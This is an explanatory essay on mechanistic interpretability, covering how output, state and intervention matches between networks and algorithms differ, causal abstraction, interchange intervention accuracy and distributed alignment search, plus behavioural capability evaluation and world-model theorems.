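# Structural correspondence and the validation of mechanistic explanations of AI capabilities

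## What is being compared when a mechanism is said to match a capability?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of trained neural networks by identifying the internal parts that produce it and how those parts interact. Researchers often write such an explanation, called a mechanistic account, as an algorithm with a few steps that a person can follow, and state which part of the network carries out each step. The network and the algorithm have a structural correspondence if the network's parts and dependencies mirror those of the algorithm. Researchers commonly offer this correspondence as evidence that the account is right.

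Researchers usually want to explain a capability, meaning what a model can reliably do across an open-ended range of inputs. A score on one test set only samples that capability. The model's behavioural profile describes it more fully, as the pattern of successes, errors and transfer across inputs and conditions, including untried inputs. Two models can give the same answers on a test through very different computations, one of which may be a shortcut that fails when conditions change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this as one reason why safety researchers look inside models.

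*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes its idea of a mechanism from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. On this view, a good mechanistic explanation identifies the components responsible for the phenomenon rather than only describing a regularity, so people can also use it to work out where to intervene if they want a different result.

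### Layers, activations and circuits

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input, written as a list of numbers, and computes a new list from it. Each later layer does the same to the list before it, until the last layer produces the output. In a language model, the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The intermediate numbers are called activations, and researchers call each position in these lists a neuron. Activations change with the input, while the network's parameters, which determine how each layer computes its list, stay fixed after training.

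Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block that transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total that later layers take as input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

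Researchers can draw the network as a graph, with its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. Finding a circuit is only part of an explanation, since a researcher can list its attention heads without knowing what they compute. To explain what they compute, researchers need a second object to compare with the network.

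### Causal models and interventions

The algorithm being compared with the network is a causal model, which is a set of variables that each take their value from certain other variables by a stated function. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that anyone who explains a system by a computation commits to a causal model of that computation, if only implicitly. A computer program is a causal model, and so is a neural network, whose activations are the variables and whose layers supply the functions. The algorithm and the network can be compared because both are causal models, though the algorithm is small and has variables a person can name, while the network is huge and most of its variables have no names.

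Causal models also let an experimenter intervene on a variable by setting it to a chosen value, regardless of its usual inputs, and observing what changes downstream. In a network, the experimenter runs the computation up to some layer, overwrites one or more activations, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Common interventions remove a component's contribution (ablation) or give the component the value it would have had on a different input (an interchange intervention, also called patching).

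### Two tasks

In the hierarchical equality task, a participant sees two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs have the same relation, which is either "same" or "different". The answer is yes for A, A, B, B, because the objects match within both pairs, and for A, B, C, D, because they match in neither. The answer is no for A, B, C, C, because they match only in the second pair. Psychologists have used versions of the task since the 1980s to test relational reasoning in children and animals, because the answer depends only on the relations between the objects.

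The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, B1 and B2, and an output, C. B1 records whether the first pair matches, B2 records whether the second pair matches, and C records whether B1 and B2 are equal. Given the objects A, A, B, B, both intermediate variables hold "same" and C is "yes". If someone overrides B2 with "different", C becomes "no", although the four objects have not changed.

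Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small three-layer network on this task. It answered perfectly, even on objects that had not appeared in training. They then asked whether the network computes something like B1 and B2 on the way to its answer. They also considered two other algorithms. One stores only the relation in the first pair, and the other stores only the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step. All three algorithms solve the task without error, so the network's perfect accuracy is not evidence for any one of them over the others.

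In indirect object identification (IOI), an ordinary-language task, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave an algorithm that is sufficient for the task: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They then described a circuit of 26 attention heads that, on their account, does the same thing. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer later heads away from both occurrences of "John". The later heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

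GPT-2 small's measured performance on IOI depends on how it is scored. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates and found that the model rated the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, but gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The difference between 99.3% and 79.7% probably comes from the scoring rule and the choice of prompts. This makes any account of "the" IOI capability vague, because a circuit that explains why the model rates "Mary" above "John" does not necessarily explain why it sometimes rates a third word above both.

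The two studies also worked in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues traced influence back from the output, head by head, and identified the role of each group of heads along the way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues started with an algorithm and looked for its variables in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Both approaches lead to a claim that a network and an algorithm match.

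### Three grades of match

"Match" can mean at least three things, which differ in strength. In an output match, the network and the algorithm give the same answer to every input under consideration. A state match also requires a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables that gives the right values on every input. For example, when B1 is "same" in the algorithm, the mapping must give "same" for B1 from the network's activations. An intervention match requires the two systems to respond alike to interference. If a researcher overrides B1 in the algorithm and whatever the mapping assigns to B1 in the network, both answers should change in the same way or neither should change.

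Two toy programs show why the differences matter. Hierarchical equality with ten possible shapes has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible questions. One program follows the rule, computing B1, B2 and then C. The other looks up each answer in a table of 10,000 rows. The two programs give identical outputs on all 10,000 questions, so comparing those outputs cannot reveal how the programs differ when an eleventh shape is added. The rule still applies to the new shape, but the table has no rows for questions that include it.

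A state match does not distinguish the programs either. The row number determines the four shapes, and the shapes determine whether each pair matches, so there is a function that maps row numbers to the correct values of B1 and B2. That function does all the comparing itself, but a state match is possible without it. The table program could also log, for each question, whether the first pair matched and whether the second did. B1 and B2 could then be read directly from the log. The state match would be as good as possible, even though the program does not use the log to produce its answer.

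Intervening on the two programs shows the difference between them. When both are given two circles and two stars, the rule program sets B1 and B2 to "same" and answers "yes". Overwriting B1 with "different" changes its answer to "no". Overwriting the corresponding log entry in the table program leaves the answer at "yes", because nothing downstream uses the log. Similarly, information that can be read from a real network's activations may play no part in its behaviour.

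### The match depends on the mapping

An intervention match does not settle the matter, because the result can depend on which interference with the network the experimenter treats as overriding B1. A defender of the table program could say that the log was the wrong place to look, and that "set B1 to different" should mean "jump to a row in which the first pair differs and the second pair is unchanged". The table then gives exactly the answers that the rule predicts.

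Geiger, Harding and Icard construct a tidier case of the same kind. Their alternative circuit for hierarchical equality has two internal variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D2. These variables determine both B1 and B2, since B1 equals D1, and B2 is "same" exactly when D1 and D2 agree. But overriding D1 alone doesn't change the output. To reproduce the effect of setting B1 to "same", an experimenter has to fix D1 and also replace the function for D2 with one that depends only on the second pair. They are inclined to accept that the circuit runs the original algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every true claim of this sort explains much.

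Too narrow a choice of mapping causes the opposite error. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network that computes "and": it should return true only if both of its inputs are true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The network has two hidden neurons,

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2  
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

and returns true when h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right. The natural guess is that h1 stands for the first input and h2 for the second. To test the guess, run the network on (false, true), but give h1 the value it has on (true, true), which is 0.60. If h1 really carried the first input, the network should now behave as if both inputs were true. But 0.60 + 0.94 is 1.54, which falls short of 1.8, and the network returns false.

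The guess fails, but the network does contain the structure. The two neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries some of both. Rotating the pair (h1, h2) back by the same angle gives new coordinates that are exactly x1 and x2. Swapping the first of these coordinates, instead of a single neuron's value, makes the network return true, as the algorithm predicts. An experimenter who tests only individual neurons would therefore reject a correct account.

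### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers mostly avoid these errors by assuming the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features, such as "this name has occurred before", as directions or linear subspaces of their activations. If a feature corresponds to a direction φ, then projecting the activations onto φ measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding or subtracting a multiple of φ changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The rotation in the "and" network is a mapping of this kind, unlike the jump between table rows. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which linear features are the best representation of all concepts, from a weak version that makes this claim only for some.

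*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) places the linear hypothesis between two rival views: that individual neurons are the special units, and that a network may encode information in arbitrary non-linear ways. The first is hard to reconcile with the many neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. The second is harder to dismiss. Networks apply non-linear functions at nearly every layer, so there is no reason in principle for them to encode information linearly.

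The evidence that networks represent concepts linearly is mixed. Researchers have often succeeded in reading concepts off activations with simple linear classifiers, and in changing a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a single direction, which fits at least the weak version of the hypothesis. But Sutter and colleagues cite what they regard as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. One clear case is small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. They store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's order of magnitude. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that nobody has yet shown a large pretrained language model using a non-linear representation for a variable that plays a causal role in a task. This may be because of how such models work, or because most people have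 searched with linear tools. Either way, researchers assume the hypothesis when they make the comparison, so a match that relies on it is no more certain than the hypothesis itself.

### What it would mean to certify a mechanism

When a researcher says that a good match certifies a mechanistic account, this could mean three things. The weakest is that the match supports the account, because the experiment could have contradicted it and did not. A stronger meaning is that the account has met a standard whose criteria other people can apply too. Wang and colleagues tried to meet such a standard for IOI, requiring that the circuit do the task as well as the whole model, contain every component the model uses for it, and contain no irrelevant ones. They reported that their circuit did clearly better than a naive alternative but failed the most demanding tests. The strongest meaning is proof that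 the match holds for every input in a stated range. Someone could prove this for the two toy programs by checking all 10,000 questions. Nobody can check a language model's possible inputs one by one, because they include every text that fits in its window.

How much certainty is enough depends on who will rely on the result. A researcher choosing the next experiment needs only some supporting evidence. An auditor signing off a model, or a regulator comparing evidence from two companies, would need a standard that gives the same result whoever applies it. Some safety claims need still stronger evidence. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. They list verifying such an absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic evidence, along with providing guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested. A developer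 who releases a model because of such a guarantee is relying on something close to proof. The same survey describes mechanistic explanations as often incomplete, even when experiments have confirmed that the computation they identify plays a causal role.

An output match is too weak to identify a mechanism, and a state match can rest on information that the network never uses. An intervention match is the most demanding of the three, but its value depends on which mappings one allows. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction, the formal theory of intervention matches, as necessary for a valid interpretation, and calls for further theory to complement it. This leaves the question of which kind of match an account needs, and what else it needs, to be a good explanation of a capability.

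## What can behaviour alone show about a capability and its mechanism?

Researchers usually find out what a model can do by giving it inputs and scoring its outputs. This takes few resources, requires no access to the model's activations, and supplies the facts that a mechanistic account has to explain. But a model can fail a test despite having the capability being tested, or pass without having it.

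### What it takes to have a capability

A model has a capability only if it succeeds reliably across a range of questions. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin show why one correct answer is not enough, using the example of a program that picks every word at random and so will occasionally answer any question correctly.

An account of capabilities must also separate what a model can do from how well it does under particular conditions. A model's score can change with the wording of the prompt, the way software splits text into tokens and the rule for choosing words from the model's probabilities, even though its parameters stay the same. Harding and Sharadin argue that training chat models to refuse harmful requests mostly makes them less likely to attempt harmful tasks, and leaves their ability to do those tasks intact.

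Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, reports a clear case of a model scoring poorly on something it can do. Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule together with an emergency, such as air trapped in the chest under pressure. When told to report all significant findings, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, mentioned the emergency almost every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, it mentioned the emergency in only 8% of cases. GPT-4o could evidently recognise the emergencies, because it reported them from the same text under the broader instruction. Across the seven models in the study, the gap between the two instructions ranged from minimal to complete.

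Success on a test can also be misleading evidence of a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has already seen these vases with their labels, or because the forgeries in this collection happen to be in the worst condition. They give real examples of both problems. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on sentences for which those rules give the wrong answer. GPT-4 had memorised most of a public dataset that researchers use to test causal reasoning.

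Their definition excludes these coincidences. A model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever an attempt at the task is the best explanation of its output. "Attempt" here implies nothing about intentions. The output should change when the relevant part of the input changes, and stay the same when only an irrelevant part does. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". If it is following an instruction to always output 57, it will still answer 57 after 23 becomes 24. If it is following an instruction to pick a random number between 50 and 60, its answer will probably change even when only the wording does. The evaluator discards outputs that fail these checks and scores the rest.

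Evaluators can abuse the discarding step, since dismissing every failure as a non-attempt can make almost any model look capable. So Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to fix the test for attempts in advance, and to trust the result less when few outputs count as attempts. They also accept that behaviour never fully settles which explanation of an output is best, and that evaluators may have to intervene on the model's internal representations to decide. On their account, whether a model has a capability can depend on facts about its mechanism.

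### Whether a test measures the capability it names

A model that can add reliably may still be poor at mathematical reasoning, so a benchmark made of addition problems would be a bad test of the broader ability. Reasoning ability is what psychologists call a construct, an attribute that they cannot observe directly. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure.

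*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of construct validity. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, the construct must exist, and differences in it must cause differences in scores. For Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence supports how people interpret and use the scores. Freiesleben prefers the oldest account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines a construct by its place in a nomological network, a set of stated links between the construct, other constructs and things people can observe.

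For reasoning, Freiesleben takes the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which divides reasoning into narrower tasks, such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms, and links it to other abilities, such as working memory. The researcher builds a benchmark for each narrow task and checks that its questions represent the task, that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task, and that its scores predict the outcomes they are meant to predict. A weighted average of the task scores gives the reasoning score. The researcher then tests many models and calculates the correlations between scores. Reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores and be unrelated to emotional-intelligence scores. If the correlations are different, either the benchmarks or the network must be wrong, and the researcher cannot tell which from the data. Freiesleben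 would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine learning researchers have only begun to develop rigorous ways of validating them.

This is clearly better than calling a benchmark a test of reasoning just because its questions look hard. Freiesleben acknowledges that the network describes human abilities and that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models. A more serious limitation for studying mechanisms is that the correlations are across models. They may show that models with good memory scores tend to have good reasoning scores, but not what happens inside any of those models.

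Borsboom's causal account addresses what causes the behaviour. Freiesleben thinks interpretability research could support this account by finding robust mappings between internal structures and the behaviour that people associate with a complex capability, but considers the results so far too narrow. Most concern things like addition or a single landmark.

### What the errors can reveal

A behavioural profile has to be detailed enough to contradict a proposed mechanism. An overall score leaves out the necessary detail, so the profile should record the wrong answers and report accuracy separately for each condition in which rival mechanisms would perform differently. It should also show whether performance transfers to new materials and whether irrelevant changes, such as rewording, alter the result.

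Two hypothetical models each answer 200 addition questions, each with a pair of two-digit numbers. Half of the questions require carrying from the units column. Half of the questions that require carrying, and half of those that don't, appeared in the training data.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Correct answers** | | |
| No carry, in training data | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| No carry, new | 48 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
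| Carry, in training data | 2 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Carry, new | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| All questions | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| **Wrong answers** | | |
| Exactly 10 too small | 95 | 3 |
| Too large or too small by 1 | 1 | 78 |
| Other | 4 | 19 |

Both models score 50%. Model A answers correctly when there is nothing to carry, whether or not the question is new, and its wrong answers are nearly always 10 too small. For 27 + 38, it answers 55 instead of 65. A system that adds each column separately and drops the carry would make the same error. Model B does well only on questions from its training data, and most of its wrong answers are off by 1, as they would be if it looked up a similar question and gave that question's answer.

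The two explanations predict different results on further tests. If Model A adds columns and drops every carry, it should answer 276 + 385 with 551, which is 110 too small. Model B should do badly on nearly all three-digit questions that were not in its training data. It might also do worse on reworded versions of the familiar questions if it stored them as exact strings of text. Model B could still be useful in a shop where customers ask only the familiar questions. Harding and Sharadin would say that it has an ability specific to that setting but lacks the general one.

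Even this profile does not determine Model A's mechanism. A network might answer 55 because it never computes the carry, or because it computes the carry correctly and a later component overwrites it. Networks with these two faults would need different repairs. More tests could rule out other explanations, such as a table of wrong answers, but they could not distinguish the two if their outputs always agree.

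### Whether competence requires an internal model

Some mathematical results appear to go further and derive internal structure from competent behaviour. An early one is the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970). It shows only that some optimal controller of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function may be trivial. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that this is much less than the theorem's common summary, that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees follows a function of the room's temperature, but few people would say that it has a model of the room.

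Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result for an agent that makes a single decision in an environment with a fixed causal structure. The agent faces a large family of changes to that environment and is told which change has taken place. If it always makes the best possible choice, then for almost all such tasks an observer can reconstruct the causal structure from its choices. The reconstruction covers every variable that affects the agent's payoff, including those the agent cannot see.

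Choices can reveal a probability. Suppose an inspector has to call a hidden machine part "sound" or "faulty" and earns a point for being right. Normally 20% of parts are faulty. The experimenter then announces that, with probability q, someone has replaced the part with a faulty one. The chance of a fault is now q + (1 − q) × 0.2, which reaches one half when q is 0.375. An ideal inspector switches from "sound" to "faulty" at that value, so an observer who sees only where the switch happens can calculate the original 20%. The proof uses switching points like this one to recover whole networks of variables.

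The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent's decision must not change the parts of the environment that affect its payoff, the best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the changes must cover every variable. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best ones, the reconstruction becomes less accurate and may omit weak causal links.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions do affect their surroundings. They assume a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, with fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent must be able to pursue goals that consist of up to n subgoals in sequence. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action in one state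 leads to another state, an observer can estimate P from the agent's behaviour with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for an ideal agent (δ = 0) that handles 51 subgoals. An agent with half the best possible success rate would need to handle 101 subgoals to give the same guarantee. Rare events are harder to recover, since when P is 0.01 the bound for the ideal agent is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. Agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action need no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal behaviour by these agents gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to settings with hidden information and randomness, and to less general agents.

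It is hard to know whether a real model meets these conditions, because a benchmark covers only a small sample of the situations the model might face. But the conditions may be stricter than necessary. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate world models from agents that strongly violated the competence assumptions.

The larger problem is what it means for an agent to "contain" a world model. The observer recovers the model using only the agent's policy, which is what the agent would do in each situation for each goal. Any two agents with the same policy therefore yield the same world model, even if one simulates the consequences of its actions and the other uses a lookup table. The theorem cannot show where a network stores the information, what form it takes, or whether any component uses it to make predictions. The recovered structure is also that of the environment,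 and many different algorithms could use it to choose actions.

Finding out how a network encodes its information takes a different sort of experiment. Richens and Everitt cite work on a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations. When they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

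### Matching human vision

Even if competent agents must contain information about their environment, two systems with the same competence may work in different ways. Some neural networks match people closely on vision benchmarks, but Bowers and colleagues argue that such a match does not establish that the networks and people share a mechanism. Suppose that people recognise cats by their outline and a network recognises them by their fur. Ordinary photographs show both features, so the people and the network would usually agree. They would disagree about a cat's outline filled with tree bark, but a benchmark made of ordinary photographs would not include that image.

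The theorems do not count against this argument, because they require good performance across a far wider range of changes than a fixed set of photographs covers. Even when that requirement is met, they guarantee only that the information is present.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, raise similar doubts about using large pretrained models to explain human thought. Psychologists often design an experiment around a few conditions in which rival theories make different predictions, and a model can fit the human data well on average but fail in those conditions. The fit also depends on a linking hypothesis, the rule that relates a model's outputs to a human measurement. For a digit puzzle, a researcher might ask a language model for the answer, or might treat an answer the model finds improbable as equivalent to a slow human response.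 A model may fit the human data well under one of these rules but not the other.

Shah and colleagues recommend testing a broader range of related effects and comparing several models, including versions with components removed. In their view, a match in a single model proves at most that a system of that kind can produce the behaviour. Comparing models with and without a component can show which features the behaviour depends on, but it requires researchers to intervene on the network as well as observe its outputs.

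## How does causal abstraction test whether a network implements an algorithm?

Before testing whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher has to decide which interventions on the network correspond to which interventions on the algorithm. Causal abstraction is the mathematical theory of this correspondence. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that use the theory to relate detailed and simplified descriptions of weather patterns, batteries and epidemics. Neural networks are easier to study this way than the weather, because a researcher can read and set every activation exactly.

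### The basic condition

We call the network L, for "low-level", and the algorithm H, for "high-level". Running either one means computing all its variables in order, from the inputs to the output. Run(L) is the list of all the resulting values, including every activation. L_i is the network with intervention i applied. Giving a system an input also counts as an intervention, because it sets the input variables.

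The comparison uses two maps. The map τ (tau) turns a complete list of the network's values into values for the algorithm's variables. The map ω (omega) turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers.

A researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. The researcher also translates the intervention itself, applies it to the algorithm, and runs that. The two results must agree on every variable in the algorithm, including the intermediate ones. If the algorithm has only inputs and an output, and the only interventions are on the inputs, this condition requires only that the outputs match.

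The maps don't have to cover everything in the network. For example, setting one activation to a million probably corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, so ω can omit it. But every value and every intervention under consideration in the algorithm must have at least one counterpart in the network. Otherwise a researcher could pass the test by never intervening on B1.

Interventions on two different variables must also give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must replace the first. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call a set of interventions with these properties an intervention algebra. These properties exclude operations such as "reverse whatever value B1 has", because doing that twice restores the original value.

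### Giving each variable its own neurons

In an exact transformation, τ can depend on the whole network at once, so it need not identify a particular place where the network stores B1. Constructive abstraction is stricter because it assigns each variable in the algorithm its own non-overlapping group of neurons and a function that converts the group's activations into the variable's value. These functions determine τ and ω. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the basic condition holds for these maps.

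Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to produce any such assignment: ignoring some neurons, combining others into groups, and treating different activation patterns within a group as the same value. They illustrate the last operation with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson target, it would also have pecked at a scarlet one, so an explanation of the pecking should mention red and ignore the shade.

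### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network for hierarchical equality that shows all three operations. Its inputs x1, x2, x3 and x4 are each 0 or 1, so there are two possible objects. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. The first hidden layer has four neurons:

u1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)  
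u2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)  
u3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)  
u4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

If the first pair matches, u1 and u2 are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. The neurons u3 and u4 do the same for the second pair. The next layer compares the pairs:

v1 = ReLU(u1 + u2 − u3 − u4)  
v2 = ReLU(u3 + u4 − u1 − u2)  
v3 = ReLU(u1 + u2)  
v4 = ReLU(u3 + u4)

The output is

y = ReLU(v1 + v2 − 0.99·v3 − 0.99·v4).

An output of 0 means "yes" (the pairs have the same relation), and a positive output means "no". When exactly one pair matches, v1 + v2 and v3 + v4 are both 1, which gives an output of 0.01. When both pairs match, all four values are 0, and so is the output. When neither matches, v1 and v2 are 0 but v3 and v4 are both 1, so the sum is −1.98 and ReLU turns it into 0. The network therefore answers all 16 possible questions correctly.

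The proposed assignment maps neurons u1 and u2 to the variable B1, and u3 and u4 to B2. Each variable is "same" if its two neurons have equal values and "different" otherwise, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "different". The assignment ignores the v layer.

A researcher can test it with the question (0, 0, 0, 1), in which only the first pair matches. The researcher runs the network on another question, (1, 0, 0, 0), and copies the values of u1 and u2 from that run into the run on the original question.

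| | Original question (0, 0, 0, 1) | Other question (1, 0, 0, 0) | Original after copying u1 and u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u1 to u4** | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| **v1 to v4** | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| **Output y** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Answer** | no | no | yes |

The algorithm gives the same result. Changing B1 from "same" to "different" makes it equal to B2, so C changes from "no" to "yes". The network's output is now "yes", although neither question has that answer on its own.

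There are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to choose the two questions, but a short argument covers them all. The later layers depend on the first pair only through u1 + u2, so copying both neurons always gives the answer for the first pair of one question combined with the second pair of the other. The same argument works for B2.

A wrong assignment quickly fails this test. Suppose a researcher assigns B1 to the neuron u1 alone. On the question (0, 1, 0, 0), u1 is 0 and the network answers "no". If the assignment were right, copying in u1's value from a question that begins (0, 0) would set B1 to "same" and change the answer to "yes". But u1 is 0 on that question too, so the answer stays "no".

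The example also shows why the conversion function has to be undefined for activations that never occur. No question makes u1 and u2 both equal to 1. If a researcher forces them to 1 when the second pair matches, the network outputs 0.02, or "no". But because the two neurons are equal, the rule for reading B1 gives "same", and the algorithm would answer "yes". The network and the algorithm still match for the activations that do occur.

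### Changing the coordinates first

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote this network by hand, so its neurons correspond to the algorithm's variables. Training usually spreads each piece of information over many neurons that also carry other information, as in the "and" network. Constructive abstraction alone would miss the structure in such networks, because its groups of neurons can't overlap.

The remedy is to translate the network into new variables before grouping them. A translation is an invertible function from the old values to the new ones, so it loses no information. The translated network's functions convert the new values back to the old ones, apply the original network's functions, and convert the result to the new values. The translated network is the same network in different coordinates, so it is always an exact transformation of the original.

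Setting one new coordinate usually means adjusting several neurons at once. After a rotation, for example, changing one coordinate while holding the others fixed changes every neuron that contributes to it, by an amount that depends on the current activations. Ordinary interventions cannot do this because they replace a neuron's function with a constant. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore extend the theory to interventions that turn a system's existing functions into new ones.

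Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two steps in a relation called abstraction-under-translation. Given a class of permitted maps, an algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if some map in the class translates the network into a model and the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of that model. By their definition, a network implements an algorithm if this relation holds for a suitable class of maps.

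They do not settle which class is suitable. It could contain only rotations, all invertible linear functions, or every invertible function, although the last choice makes matches far too easy to find. The choice can change the result. For example, in their alternative circuit for hierarchical equality, the translation that recovers B1 and B2 from D1 and D2 is not linear, so a researcher who permits only rotations cannot use it.

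### Interchange interventions

The theory does not specify which interventions to test. A network's activations can take an enormous number of values, most of which never occur. The researcher also starts without a function for reading B1 from a trained network's activations.

Interchange interventions, like the copying in the worked example, deal with both problems. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the source, and records the activations assigned to B1. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, called the base, and replaces its B1 activations with the recorded ones. The copied values must be realistic because the network produced them. The researcher also knows what they should represent, because the algorithm gives a value for B1 on the same source.

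If two sources produce identical activations but the algorithm gives them different values of B1, the assignment cannot be right. The neuron u1 failed for this reason, since it is 0 whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (0, 1).

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests that the network passes. Let N(b, s) be the network's answer to base b after the researcher copies in the activations from source s. Let A(b, s) be the algorithm's answer to b when the corresponding variable has the value it takes on s. For a set D of base–source pairs,

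IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)],

where the sum runs over all pairs in D, |D| is the number of pairs, and 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. When the base and source are always the same input, copying changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

A researcher can also take B1 from one source and B2 from another, which greatly increases the number of possible tests. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues wrote a larger network by hand for hierarchical equality with three shapes, which has 3⁴ = 81 possible questions. A base can be combined with one source in 6,561 ways and with two sources in 531,441 ways. They provide code that confirms the match.

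IIA checks less than the basic condition because it compares only the final answers. If an intervention leaves the network with the wrong values for both B1 and B2, the two still agree or disagree as they should. The final answer is therefore right, and the intervention counts as a success.

### Distributed alignment search

For a long time, researchers looked for matches by trying one group of neurons after another. A layer of only 20 neurons has more than a million possible groups, and an exhaustive search still misses any variable that shares its neurons with another. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed a method that learns a suitable rotation instead. They called it distributed alignment search (DAS). It works as follows:

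1. Choose a layer of the network, a variable in the algorithm, and the number of coordinates, k, that the variable may occupy. Start with an arbitrary rotation.
2. Choose a base and a source, run the network on both, and record their activations at that layer.
3. Rotate both lists of activations.
4. Replace the k chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
5. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers to get the network's answer.
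6. Make the corresponding change in the algorithm and compare its answer with the network's.
7. Adjust the rotation so that the network gives the algorithm's answer a higher probability, then repeat with another base and source.

The network's own parameters stay fixed throughout. The adjustment in the last step uses gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, which needs a score that changes smoothly. IIA changes only when an answer flips, so DAS instead minimises cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the algorithm's answer a low probability.

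Steps 3 to 5 amount to a single formula. If h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and source, the new activations are

h′ = h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b).

Here R is a matrix whose k rows are the chosen directions, and Rᵀ is its transpose. The rows are perpendicular unit vectors. The formula replaces the part of the base activations that lies along these directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

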